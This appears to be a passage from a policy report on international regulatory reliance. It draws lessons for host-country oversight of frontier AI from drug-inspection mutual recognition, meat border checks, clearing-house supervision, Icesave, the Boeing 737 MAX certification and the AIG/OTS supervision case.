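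The US and the EU had signed an earlier agreement in 1998 but never fully put it into practice. According to the trade article *USA and EU adopt Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the FDA thought only some European countries had inspection systems comparable to its own, while the EU insisted on a single agreement for all its members. They also argued repeatedly about sharing detailed results. Congress made sharing easier in 2012 by letting the FDA give certain trade secrets from inspections to foreign governments that could keep them confidential.

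### How the two sides assessed each other

The eventual compromise was a single agreement with the EU under which the FDA assessed each country's inspectors separately. From September 2014, FDA staff observed the EU's audits of its national authorities. The auditors accompanied inspectors to factories and scored each authority on 78 indicators, based on those of an international association of drug inspectorates. The FDA then reviewed each country's laws, conflict-of-interest rules, training records and a sample of its inspection reports.

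To pass, an authority had to be "capable". It needed the legal power to inspect, adequate resources, trained inspectors and the means to protect the public from bad drugs. It also had to manage conflicts of interest, reduce risks and properly oversee the factories in its territory. Its procedures did not have to match the FDA's. This test is much more demanding than California's incident-reporting clause, which compares only written requirements.

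The EU had only one authority to assess, the FDA, and approved it in June 2017. The FDA took longer to recognise the EU's national authorities. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) lists seven current EU members that the FDA had recognised by November 2017. The FDA added the others in stages and finished with Slovakia in July 2019, almost five years after it began observing audits. It did not finish assessing the authorities for animal medicines until May 2026.

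These regulators were among the best funded in the world, and the European ones already worked under common EU law. A country assessing American oversight of AI would have fewer authorities to examine but much less oversight to observe, because no American official regularly inspects a frontier developer.

The agreement also leaves out some of the products that are hardest to make safely. It excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, and does not yet cover human vaccines, medicines made from plasma, experimental medicines or advanced therapies such as gene therapy. The two sides can add some of these later, but they were still discussing vaccines and plasma products in 2025, eight years after the agreement took effect.

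Each side kept the right to inspect any factory in the other's territory. The agreement also lets either side refuse a partner's inspection document "in specific circumstances", as the trade article *Despite MRA* notes. The two sides share facts but decide separately how to act on them. After a bad inspection, a European authority might issue a statement that bars the factory's products from the EU market, while the FDA might send the company a warning letter.

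### What happened to duplicate inspections

The agreement's first results were encouraging. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reported that the FDA had postponed 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports. It also reported that European authorities had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA 14 at theirs. In 2019 the FDA credited the agreement with a 25 per cent cut in its routine inspections in the EU, according to the trade article *MRA*. Since July 2019, European importers have not had to retest batches of human medicines made in the United States if the manufacturer has already tested them there.

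The FDA's annual reports to Congress give later figures, for fiscal years ending in September.

| Fiscal year | Partners' inspections in the EU that the FDA recognised | FDA's own inspections in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 170 | 287 |
| 2024 | 177 | 234 |
| 2025 | 368 | 227 |

The number of recognised inspections more than doubled in 2025, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments FY 2025*. But the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counted only 61 partner inspections that year. The second report covers a narrower range of products, though that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. The count of the FDA's own inspections is also hard to interpret because it includes factories that make medical devices, which the agreement does not cover.

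Some duplication remains. About three-quarters of the FDA's inspections in the EU in 2023 concerned work that the agreement would have covered, according to the trade article *More FDA Inspections again*. FDA officials told GAO that they might still visit if a European inspection had a different scope, if a confidential informant had raised concerns, or if they expected a court case. The two sides also classify some products differently. For example, the FDA regulates sunscreen as a drug, while European authorities regulate it as a cosmetic.

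Habit and wording also hinder reliance. EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, complained in its *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026) that some regulators' internal guidance requires their own staff to visit at least every five years. Other regulators hesitate to rely on a report because it describes the scope of the inspection in slightly different words.

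The companies in that survey reported 25 per cent fewer inspections than in 2015–2019, which the association took as a sign that reliance was working. But the drop may also have come from a shortage of FDA inspectors. The agency carried out 36 per cent fewer inspections in 2023 than in 2019, and told GAO that this was partly because it had lost staff. Trusting a partner may let a regulator use its staff well, but a drop caused by inspectors quitting only means less checking.

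All these figures measure work saved, so they provide little evidence of whether medicines stayed as safe. Abdoo acknowledged that the FDA needed better data. A committee of the US National Academies had reviewed similar agreements worldwide, some decades old, and found surprisingly little evidence about their successes and failures. The case for the agreement therefore rests mainly on the careful assessment that preceded it and on the FDA's freedom to return to a factory when it has doubts.

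### What the agreement saved, and what it takes to maintain

The savings are probably substantial. According to FDA's *Inspections of Establishments*, the agency spent about $95.8 million of its general funding on 1,031 foreign inspections of drug and device factories in 2024, or roughly $93,000 each. At that average, 177 European inspections would have cost about $16 million. The real saving could be higher, because the figure leaves out spending funded by industry fees, or lower, because a trip to France may cost less than one to rural India.

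To rely on each other's factory inspections, the EU and the FDA have to keep checking each other's inspectors. European auditors made nine on-site visits to EU authorities in 2025, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). An FDA representative attended all four of the working group's meetings that year. The FDA also reassesses its partners regularly. These meetings and audits cost far less than hundreds of factory inspections, but they have to continue for as long as the two sides rely on each other.

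Relying on a partner also means depending on its budget. European inspectors sometimes visit factories in India and China, and the FDA used about 30 of their reports from such countries in 2021. By 2023 that number had fallen below five, because the Europeans were travelling less. Many factories in those countries also have separate production lines for the American and European markets, and European inspectors look only at the European lines. The factory pays for a European inspection, and that payment may not cover extra work for the FDA.

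AI developers can also offer different safeguards in different markets, so American test results for Claude might not apply to the version that Rwandan ministries use.

The FDA has agreements only with the EU, Britain and Switzerland. India and China together have nearly 40 per cent of the foreign factories that make drugs for Americans, but FDA officials told GAO that both countries' capacity to oversee their factories was an obstacle to an agreement. The officials also considered Norway and Iceland, whose regulators are more developed, but decided they had too few factories to justify the effort. The FDA therefore relies on other regulators in the places that worry it least, and can send the inspectors this frees up to riskier ones.

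### How regulators with few staff use others' work

GAO interviewed seven foreign regulators and found that those of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland and Britain used other regulators' inspection results in most of their decisions about foreign manufacturers. They did so partly because they had small inspection teams and limited money. Japan's regulator also used shared results, but never as its only evidence.

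The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends reliance as a general principle for both rich and poor countries. Under WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021), a national regulator should use others' work where it can and concentrate on work that can't be done abroad, such as watching for side effects, checking products on the local market and overseeing local manufacturers and distributors. A regulator that relies on a foreign assessment remains responsible for its own decision, even if that assessment was wrong.

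Countries that rely on a foreign regulator also have practical reasons to keep the final decision. The foreign regulator weighs a medicine's benefits and risks for its own patients. For example, it might approve a vaccine that must stay frozen until shortly before use. A country where many clinics lack reliable electricity could accept all the trial results and still reasonably refuse the vaccine, or approve it only for city hospitals. It would need someone who knows the clinics to make that decision, but it would not have to repeat the trials.

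Britain has used reliance for new medicines since January 2024, under its International Recognition Procedure. A company can apply if the regulator of Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland or the United States has already approved the same product. The company submits the foreign regulator's assessment with its application to Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The MHRA aims to decide within 60 days if the foreign approval is less than two years old and the case is straightforward. It allows 110 days for older approvals or more complicated products, such as gene therapies.

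British officials review parts of the application instead of repeating the whole assessment, and they can reject it if they find the evidence too weak. Unlike mutual recognition, the procedure does not require two countries to accept each other's approvals, so Rwanda could copy it for AI.

Reliance can also be fast in poorer countries. By late 2025, 41 national authorities had joined a scheme in which they use WHO's assessments of diagnostic tests. They had registered 38 products in an average of 71 days. This is good evidence that patients get access to tests sooner, but not that the authorities catch bad tests as reliably as they would with a full review.

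The quality of the foreign work still matters. The FDA sometimes uses reports from regulators with which it has no recognition agreement, but it has to judge each one separately, which takes a lot of staff time. One three-page report had too little detail to be useful. A host country could easily have the same trouble with a developer's published test results if it did not know how the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities.

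WHO helps small countries choose which medicines regulators to trust by examining how the regulators work and grading them on a four-level scale. Rwanda's medicines regulator reached the third level in December 2024. AI regulators have no comparable grading. The World Internet Conference's comparison of 24 countries relied on public information, so a host country cannot use it to find out how well officials do their jobs.

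### How American border checks caught a failure in Brazil

The United States accepts meat only from countries whose inspection systems it considers equivalent to its own. The Food Safety and Inspection Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, makes that decision and then checks it in three ways. It reviews documents on the country's laws and inspection programmes, which the foreign government updates each year. It sends auditors abroad, normally at least once every three years, to see whether inspectors in slaughterhouses and laboratories do what the documents describe. It also inspects the meat again on arrival.

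At the border, inspectors check every shipment for incorrect papers, faulty labels and transport damage. They examine some shipments more closely, which can include opening boxes or testing samples in a laboratory. If a foreign plant's products fail, inspectors closely examine more of its later shipments.

In August 2016, the U.S. Department of Agriculture allowed Brazil to sell fresh beef in the United States, where it could previously sell only processed beef. In March 2017, Brazilian federal police announced an investigation into meat companies suspected of bribing government inspectors to approve products or overlook violations. The alleged bribery threatened the arrangement because the United States relied on Brazilian inspectors to certify the meat.

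The American agency began inspecting all Brazilian meat on arrival. By 22 June 2017 it had refused entry to 106 lots of beef products, about 1.9 million pounds, over concerns about public health, sanitary conditions and animal health. It had rejected 11 per cent of Brazil's fresh beef, compared with about 1 per cent of shipments from the rest of the world. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since inspectors examined every Brazilian shipment closely but only a sample of the others. Even so, the Brazilian figure alone gave the agency strong grounds to act.

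Brazil had already stopped five plants from exporting beef to the United States, but the Department of Agriculture decided this was not enough and suspended all imports of Brazilian fresh beef that day. The department said none of the rejected meat had reached the American market. Brazil's agriculture ministry attributed the problem largely to abscesses caused by the foot-and-mouth disease vaccine. The United States reopened its market in February 2020, after further audits.

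The police found the suspected bribery, which a foreign auditor on a short, planned visit would have struggled to uncover. Border inspectors could not tell whether anyone had taken a bribe, but they found that too much of the beef was unfit to sell, which gave the United States evidence that did not depend on the Brazilian inspectors whose honesty was in doubt.

The case also shows why a host might want to increase its checks quickly. Suppose 11 of every 100 shipments are bad and inspectors closely examine ten at random. They would have about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one bad shipment, which would be a useful warning, but on average they would stop only about one of the 11. To keep the other ten out, they would have to examine every shipment, as inspectors did with Brazilian meat from March 2017.

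AI has a partial equivalent to this border check. Rwanda could ask Claude a set of medical questions in Kinyarwanda and have nurses mark the answers, without relying on anyone in the United States. It could test a small sample each month and a much larger one after a bad result or a report of trouble elsewhere. But it could not learn from the answers whether Anthropic protected its model weights from theft or how the model had behaved in internal tests.

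### Closer supervision of the most important clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller in a financial trade and pays what is owed if one of them defaults. This concentrates the risk of default in one company. Much of the clearing of derivatives in euros takes place in London, so after Britain voted to leave the EU, European officials had to decide how much to rely on British supervision of clearing houses whose failure could damage EU banks.

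Under rules that took effect in 2020, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, sorts foreign clearing houses into tiers. It considers how large and complex their business is, what their failure would do to EU markets, and whether European customers could go elsewhere. Tier 1 clearing houses are not important enough to threaten the EU's financial system. If the European Commission has found their home country's regime equivalent to the EU's, they mainly follow home rules under home supervision.

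Tier 2 clearing houses must meet EU requirements as well, and ESMA supervises them alongside the home authority. Like the SEC with foreign swap dealers, ESMA can demand records and inspect them, and it can also fine them. It placed two London companies, LCH and ICE Clear Europe, in this tier in 2020 and has since included them in stress tests, which estimate whether a clearing house could survive the default of its largest members during a market crash.

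A Tier 2 clearing house can ask ESMA to accept compliance with comparable home-country rules in place of EU rules, which reduces duplication. ESMA still supervises the clearing house and can check whether the home rules work as expected. If ESMA decides that direct supervision is not enough because a clearing house is so important, it can recommend that the Commission stop EU firms from using some of that clearing house's services. ESMA considered this for some services of the two London clearing houses in 2021 but concluded that the costs would outweigh the benefits.

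ESMA could justify direct supervision without finding the Bank of England incompetent, because even a well-supervised clearing house can be too important for a host to leave entirely to the home supervisor. In a crisis, the home authority might reasonably protect its own banks and taxpayers first. Neither London clearing house has failed since the rules took effect, so nobody yet knows how well the two supervisors would work together if one did.

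A host country could sort AI developers in the same way, by how much harm their failure could do locally. Rwanda might rely on home authorities for a chatbot that a few hundred people use for entertainment, and reserve its own experts for a model its health ministry depends on. The EU's closest equivalent to ESMA is the AI Office, which already has direct legal authority over frontier developers but would need enough specialists to exercise that authority.

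### What the checks cost and what they could find

The regulators fund their checks in different ways. American taxpayers fund most of the meat inspections, while clearing houses pay fees to ESMA and drug companies pay application fees in Britain. Charging the developer would suit a host country with a small budget, but a developer might leave a small market if the fee exceeded its earnings there. Several small hosts could reduce that risk by sharing the cost of one assessment.

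Remote checks save travel costs but have limits. During the pandemic, the FDA asked factories for records instead of visiting, and could punish those that refused. It also toured a few factories by video, but the companies controlled the cameras and the FDA had no power to make them show a particular machine. All ten current and former FDA investigators GAO interviewed preferred visits in most circumstances. Officials said remote assessments took about as long as inspections, excluding travel.

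| Monitoring tool | Who paid | How often regulators used it | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing audits of a partner's drug inspectors | FDA and European authorities | Before each EU country's recognition; nine EU audits in 2025 | Weak training, poor procedures, conflicts of interest |
| Partner's factory inspection reports | Inspected factory, for European inspections | 170 in the EU in 2023; 177 in 2024 | Faults visible on the day, within the partner's scope |
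| FDA's own inspections abroad | US taxpayers and industry fees | 1,031 in 2024, including device factories | Breaches of US rules; problems on US production lines |
| Remote requests for factory records | FDA; factories supplied staff time | Nearly 600 in 2021 in place of information from inspections | Missing tests and records, but not conditions on the factory floor |
| British review of a foreign approval | Applicant, through fees | Every application under the procedure | Weak evidence; differences between the two products |
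| Review of foreign meat inspection documents | US and exporting governments | Every year | Gaps in law and in written programmes |
| Audits of foreign meat inspection | Mainly US taxpayers | Normally at least every three years | Differences between written rules and practice |
| Re-inspection of meat at the border | Mainly US taxpayers | Basic check on every shipment; closer check on a sample, or on all Brazilian meat from March 2017 | Spoiled or contaminated meat, false labels, wrong papers |
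| Direct supervision of Tier 2 clearing houses | Clearing houses, through fees | Continuously | Too little money to survive a default; breaches of EU rules |

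## When did relying on the home regulator fail people in the host country?

American border inspectors stopped Brazil's bad beef before anyone could buy it, but two other failures of home oversight harmed people in host countries. In October 2008, hundreds of thousands of British and Dutch savers lost access to their accounts at a bank that Iceland supervised. In 2018 and 2019, 346 people died in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which other countries had approved based largely on American certification work.

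### Icesave: a British savings account under Icelandic supervision

In October 2006 Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three big banks, began offering British savers an online account called Icesave through its London branch. A branch is legally part of its parent company, so under European rules Iceland's financial regulator, the FME, was mainly responsible for supervising the London branch. An Icelandic fund guaranteed roughly the first €20,000 of each saver's money, and the British scheme covered a further amount.

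Landsbanki could have used a subsidiary, a separate British company under British supervision. The bank chose a branch because British rules would have limited how much money a subsidiary could pass to the rest of the group, according to the Special Investigation Commission's *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), part of an inquiry that Iceland's parliament ordered.

Icesave paid some of the best interest rates in Britain and grew quickly. At the end of 2006 it had about 32,000 accounts holding £775 million. A year later it had more than 131,000 accounts, and deposits peaked at £4.9 billion in January 2008.

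Britain's regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), could supervise the branch's liquidity (whether it had enough ready money to meet withdrawals) and intervene in how it marketed its accounts. But the FSA had granted Landsbanki a concession, due to last until 2011, that left liquidity to the bank's head office and the Icelandic regulator. As a result, the FSA wasn't using its most useful power, liquidity supervision, while most of the deposits were arriving.

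By February 2008, British newspapers were discussing whether savers should leave Icelandic banks. Between 10 February and 22 April, customers withdrew nearly £1 billion from Icesave, about a fifth of its deposits. On 3 March, Bank of England officials told Icelandic central bankers that they were worried about a run and about how the deposit guarantee would work in practice. The Icelanders replied that the banks' situation was "pretty good". Less than four weeks later, one of Landsbanki's two chief executives told the Icelandic central bank that the country's banks had very little chance of getting through the crisis, according to the central bank's draft minutes.

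The FSA and Landsbanki discussed moving Icesave into a British subsidiary on 14 March. The move would have brought the deposits under the British guarantee scheme, but Landsbanki would have had to transfer about a fifth of its assets to Britain to back them. When the run eased in April, the bank put off the move. On 29 May the FSA ended the liquidity concession and required a cash reserve of 5 per cent of instant-access deposits, or about £110 million. It still didn't limit how much of savers' money Landsbanki could send to Iceland.

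In July the FSA asked Landsbanki to complete the transfer to a subsidiary by the end of the year and to cap deposits at £5 billion. In August it also demanded a larger reserve and an end to marketing. Landsbanki disputed the terms and sent the FSA legal advice that the FSA could not force it to create a subsidiary. The FSA replied that it was relying on its power over liquidity, not ordering a transfer.

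The FSA did not formally use its powers to intervene until 3 October, more than six months after the March meeting. Savers withdrew £318 million over the following weekend. The FSA told Landsbanki to send £200 million to London by Monday morning, but the bank could not find the money, and the branch closed that evening.

The Dutch authorities had less time but more warning. Landsbanki launched Icesave in the Netherlands on 29 May 2008, about five weeks after the run in Britain ended. Six days before the launch, the Dutch central bank, which also supervises banks, agreed to let the branch join the Dutch guarantee scheme. The scheme would top up Iceland's guarantee to the Dutch level. By mid-July, 47,000 customers had deposited more than €500 million.

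On 14 August Dutch officials told Landsbanki and the FME that they wanted the growth to stop. According to an FME official, the Dutch had no legal power to halt the business over worries about Iceland's guarantee fund and central bank. The next day the FME assured them, based on the bank's half-year results, that Landsbanki's business was "healthy". By 10 September Dutch deposits had passed €1.5 billion.

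### Who paid the savers

When its banks collapsed, Iceland guaranteed deposits at home but not those in foreign branches. The British and Dutch authorities compensated their own savers, according to *Iceland wins case over failed bank* (2013). Another news report, *Iceland wins Icesave case at European court*, put the British government's bail-out at £2.35 billion.

The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Iceland follows European single-market rules, took Iceland to court for failing to ensure that foreign savers received the minimum guarantee. Iceland won the case in January 2013 (EFTA Court, *Application of the EFTA Surveillance Authority in the Case of Icesave Dismissed*, 2013). According to MLex's *EFTA Court* (2013), European law required Iceland to set up an industry guarantee scheme, but did not require the state to cover losses that the scheme could not afford.

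The host countries had therefore relied on a guarantee that could pay only what its fund held. In July 2008 The Times had reported that the fund held £88 million against £13.6 billion in deposits, or £1 for every £154. Landsbanki's remaining assets eventually repaid the deposit claims, but the last payment came in January 2016, more than seven years after the collapse.

Britain later became much stricter about foreign bank branches that take ordinary people's savings. In 2014 the Bank of England, which had taken over bank supervision the year before, said it expected new branches of banks from outside the European Economic Area to do little retail business. From 2018 it generally expected a foreign bank to set up a British subsidiary if its branch would hold more than £100 million in instant-access accounts for households and small businesses, or have more than 5,000 such customers. Icesave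 held about £3.5 billion outside fixed-term accounts in March 2008, about 35 times the £100 million limit. Britain could not apply this policy to banks from the European Economic Area, such as Landsbanki, until it had left the EU's single market.

The Bank of England still lets foreign branches do large wholesale business if it is satisfied with the home supervisor, so it relies on home supervision mainly where the customers are professionals.

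### The 737 MAX: what Boeing's regulator had checked

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which affected how it flew. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier models. This software could push the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, without a command from the pilot.

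MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed soon after leaving Jakarta, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported that investigators suspected a faulty sensor had wrongly indicated a stall in both cases. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2021) listed the single sensor as a safety issue, along with the software's tendency to reset and repeat its command, which meant MCAS could move the stabiliser again after pilots had corrected it.

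Other countries had not repeated the American certification. Under agreements with the United States, a foreign authority normally "validates" an American aircraft by examining selected features, such as new technology or areas where its own rules differ, and accepting the FAA's findings on the rest. This saves a lot of work, but the foreign authority has to know which features to examine. If Boeing and the FAA presented MCAS as a minor change, a foreign reviewer had little reason to examine it.

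The FAA had itself relied on Boeing for much of the work. American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, and most aviation authorities have similar arrangements. The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA had initially delegated acceptance of about 40 per cent of the project's certification plans to Boeing. The FAA later delegated more, including safety documents on MCAS that it had at first kept for itself.

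About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation that carried out work delegated by the FAA. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and covered five families of Boeing aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised the FAA for understanding too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, though it didn't think extensive delegation was unsafe in itself.

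### What Boeing left out

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing extended the software to low speeds, where the stabiliser had to move further to have the same effect. The final version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times the original limit. But the certification plans and some of the safety documents that Boeing gave the FAA did not describe the extension to low speeds.

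The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the description of MCAS scattered across several documents. Boeing kept the details of its hazard analysis, including important assumptions, in internal files. The FAA received a summary, but too late to influence the design. In early 2016 Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully know what the software did.

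PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) summed this up as Boeing withholding key information from pilots and regulators. The panel itself was more cautious, because Boeing had briefed some FAA staff on MCAS and the panel could not see what those briefings contained. Stronger evidence came in January 2021, when Boeing admitted in a settlement with the US Department of Justice that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about the software. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

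One of Boeing's hidden assumptions was that a pilot would notice a fault within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The panel found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind these times, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much slower reactions.

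The assumption also suited American crews better than some others. In the United States, an airline pilot generally needs 1,500 hours of flying experience, but some countries let co-pilots fly with a basic commercial licence. The panel noted that the assumption did not allow for this difference. Foreign passengers were therefore relying on a judgement about pilots who might have had more experience than those flying their aircraft.

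### Who grounded the aircraft, and when

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for pilots to follow if the stabiliser moved on its own. Foreign authorities then knew that a sensor fault could push the nose down, and within days Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. The authorities let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

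The second crash happened on Sunday 10 March, and several host countries grounded the MAX before the FAA, its home regulator, did. China grounded it on Monday, and Indonesia followed later that day. The FAA told other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. On Tuesday, Singapore, Australia, Britain and then the European Union stopped flights. Canada did so on Wednesday, and the United States grounded the aircraft a few hours later.

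These countries did not yet have proof of what caused the second crash. They acted because two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off within five months, and because each country had clear authority to keep an aircraft out of its airspace. The FSA had expected trouble at Icesave for months but had to argue with Landsbanki about whether it could act. A host country that keeps a simple power to suspend a product can use it on partial evidence, without first settling whether the home regulator did its job.

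Europe's aviation agency also refused to rely on the FAA's judgment of the repairs. In spring 2019 it told the Americans that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself, carry out a wider review of the flight controls and require a full understanding of both accidents. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly on 18 November 2020, and the European agency cleared it ten weeks later, after its own test flights.

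The FAA and the European agency both required simulator training and new software that compared two sensors and stopped MCAS from activating repeatedly. The European agency also let crews disconnect a false stall warning that shook the control column and might distract them, and it temporarily banned use of the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Boeing agreed to develop a further source of data on the wing's angle. The differences were modest, which suggests that the FAA's second review was much better than its first, but the European agency could now defend its approval without pointing to the FAA's.

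### Would an independent host review have found the faults?

There are good reasons to doubt that a host-country review would have caught the problem with MCAS. Foreign authorities reviewed parts of the MAX before approving it, and none of them stopped MCAS. The experts on the joint review found serious faults in 2019, but they knew about two crashes and had access to Boeing's documents and several months to work. An ordinary reviewer in 2017 would have had to pick out one piece of software from hundreds of changes.

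Brazil's aviation authority came closest to catching the problem. Before either crash, it had listed the MCAS software among the differences pilots needed to learn about when moving to the MAX, but it had not found the danger of relying on a single sensor. Still, a pilot who knows the software exists has a better chance of recognising it when it goes wrong, so an incomplete host review can be worth having.

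The Icelandic banks offer a more direct test because one of them, Kaupthing, collected most of its British savings through a British subsidiary supervised by the FSA, Kaupthing Singer & Friedlander. The subsidiary failed in the same week as Landsbanki, after the FSA decided that the subsidiary no longer met the basic conditions for its licence. A Treasury statement published by Parallel Parliament (2012) described a government note on that decision and the events around the failure.

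A committee of British MPs thought the FSA had missed earlier warnings. According to Bridging & Commercial's *FSA branded 'impotent' by MPs*, the regulator was told of problems in the accounts in 2005, before Kaupthing bought the British bank. It took no action, and had said it would not interfere with a bank that Iceland regulated. Direct supervision is of little use if the host still defers to the home regulator in practice.

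Host supervision of Kaupthing's British subsidiary did not prevent its collapse, but having a subsidiary made the failure easier to handle and gave savers a much better outcome. On 8 October 2008 the British government used emergency powers to transfer Kaupthing's online savings accounts to another bank, ING Direct, and savers kept their money. The government could not do the same for Icesave because, as the FSA later told the Special Investigation Commission, those powers covered only British companies.

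The objection is therefore strongest against a host country that hopes to find every technical fault itself, and weaker against one that wants to be able to hold the company accountable in its own courts and have a plan ready to protect users when something fails. Rwanda could plan how its clinics would work without Claude even if it had no one who could inspect the model.

### Which failures better information could have cured

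A regulator can fail because it lacks the money, staff or powers to do its job (capacity), because it has reasons not to do it (incentive), or because it does not know what is happening (information). Both cases involved all three problems, and an agreement to share more information would have helped with only some of them.

Iceland's main problem was capacity. By the middle of 2007, Landsbanki's London branch held £5.5 billion in deposits of all kinds, while Iceland's central bank had only £1.2 billion in foreign currency. The central bank could create krónur to rescue a bank, but British savers wanted pounds. Perfect information would not have given Iceland more pounds, though it might have persuaded Britain to limit the deposits a year earlier. At the FAA, two technical staff covered each Boeing programme, and some were new engineers. Sending more documents without adding staff to read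 them could have made matters worse.

Incentives were harder to fix. In August 2008 the FME asked the FSA to exempt Landsbanki from the normal limits on lending within a group, so that it could move the deposits to Britain before moving all the assets needed to back them. The Special Investigation Commission estimated that this could have left a temporary gap of about £2.5 billion, with Britain bearing any loss. The FSA understood the request and refused it. At Boeing, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the employees who were supposed to make decisions for the FAA. They needed protection from their managers, which a foreign regulator could not have provided by exchanging files with the FAA.

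No regulator had some of the missing information. Iceland's central bankers said they did not realise until 2008 that Landsbanki was sending Icesave money home. The Special Investigation Commission found that nobody had clear figures on the guarantee fund's liabilities until after the collapse. The FAA could not have passed on a full account of MCAS because it did not have one. In both cases, an agreement between regulators to share information would have failed unless it had also required the home regulator to collect the facts or let the host demand them from the company.

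Information from the FAA would have been most useful to other authorities between the two MAX crashes. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The estimate became public only a year later, at a congressional hearing. International rules on accident investigations also restricted what the FAA could tell other authorities without the consent of the country leading the investigation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that those authorities had to rely on the country that designed the aircraft to act in their interest, based on its own view of acceptable risk.

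If foreign regulators had seen the estimate that winter, some might have grounded the MAX before the Ethiopian flight, on which 157 people died. They might instead have accepted the FAA's view that the new instructions to pilots were enough until the software was ready, but each regulator could have made that decision for its own passengers.

For frontier AI, no American official has a complete safety file to share, so a host country that wanted one would have to get it from the developer.

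## How have companies and governments gamed recognition?

At Landsbanki and Boeing, supervisors lacked money, staff or information, and foreign regulators relied on them anyway. In other cases, companies or governments gamed recognition by meeting its conditions on paper, or appearing to meet them to foreign regulators, while escaping the oversight those conditions are meant to ensure. Some of this is fraud, but much of it is legal, and the people doing it may sincerely think the oversight is good enough.

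| Method | Main example | What looked right | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a convenient supervisor | AIG and the US savings-bank regulator | A federal agency supervised the whole group | The agency's main legal task was to protect one tiny bank |
| Building a regime in order to be recognised | American programme for investment banks | New capital rules and inspections | Firms could leave, and most joined before inspections were complete |
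| Making false claims | US Safe Harbor for personal data | Companies said they were members | Some had never joined or had let their membership lapse |
| Restructuring | Foreign swaps affiliates of US banks | No American company guaranteed the trades | The American parent might still rescue the affiliate |
| Staging inspections | PIP breast implants | The factory was in order when inspectors came | Staff had hidden the cheap silicone |

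### AIG and the savings-bank regulator

In 1999 the New York insurer AIG obtained a charter for a small savings bank from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal regulator of savings banks. The OTS also supervised companies that owned savings banks, so the charter placed the whole AIG group under it. Finn, an OTS regional director, put the bank's assets at $1.1 billion in *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010). The group had $1 trillion at the end of 2007, about 900 times as much.

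The arrangement became more valuable to AIG after the EU adopted its Financial Conglomerates Directive in 2002. The directive required a foreign financial group operating in Europe to have a group-wide supervisor, either a European authority or a home authority whose supervision was equivalent. France's banking regulator, the Commission Bancaire, accepted the OTS as equivalent for AIG in January 2007. AIG benefited from having a supervisor that Europe would accept, though it can't have sought its charter to satisfy the directive, which came three years later.

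According to Finn, Congress had designed the OTS's powers over parent companies mainly to keep them from harming their savings banks. The French decision gave the OTS no new powers. The OTS could examine the rest of AIG, including AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary that sold credit default swaps on bundles of mortgages and other debts. Buyers paid AIG a regular fee, and AIG promised to cover their losses if the debts went bad.

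The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) did examine this business, and in March 2006 it told AIG's board about weaknesses in the subsidiary's stress testing, accounting policies and credit risk management. The agency's *Targeted Review* (2007) records that another examination of the $119 billion subsidiary began in April 2007, three months after the French decision. Finn recalled that, after a review that year, the OTS recommended that AIG revisit the assumptions in its financial models. In June 2007 the agency took formal enforcement action against AIG's savings bank over its mortgage lending, but it relied on recommendations for the derivatives business. It didn't lower its rating of the AIG group until March 2008.

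By then AIG was already in trouble. Its models had predicted, correctly up to that point, that very few of the debts it insured would default. But many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if the debts lost market value or if rating agencies downgraded them or AIG itself. By the end of September 2008 it had handed over about $32 billion. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which examined the rescue, reported that just 125 of the subsidiary's roughly 44,000 contracts had driven the losses.

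In August 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision was still "generally comfortable" with AIG's access to cash, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, but officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York disagreed. On 16 September the New York Fed lent AIG $85 billion to keep it from collapsing.

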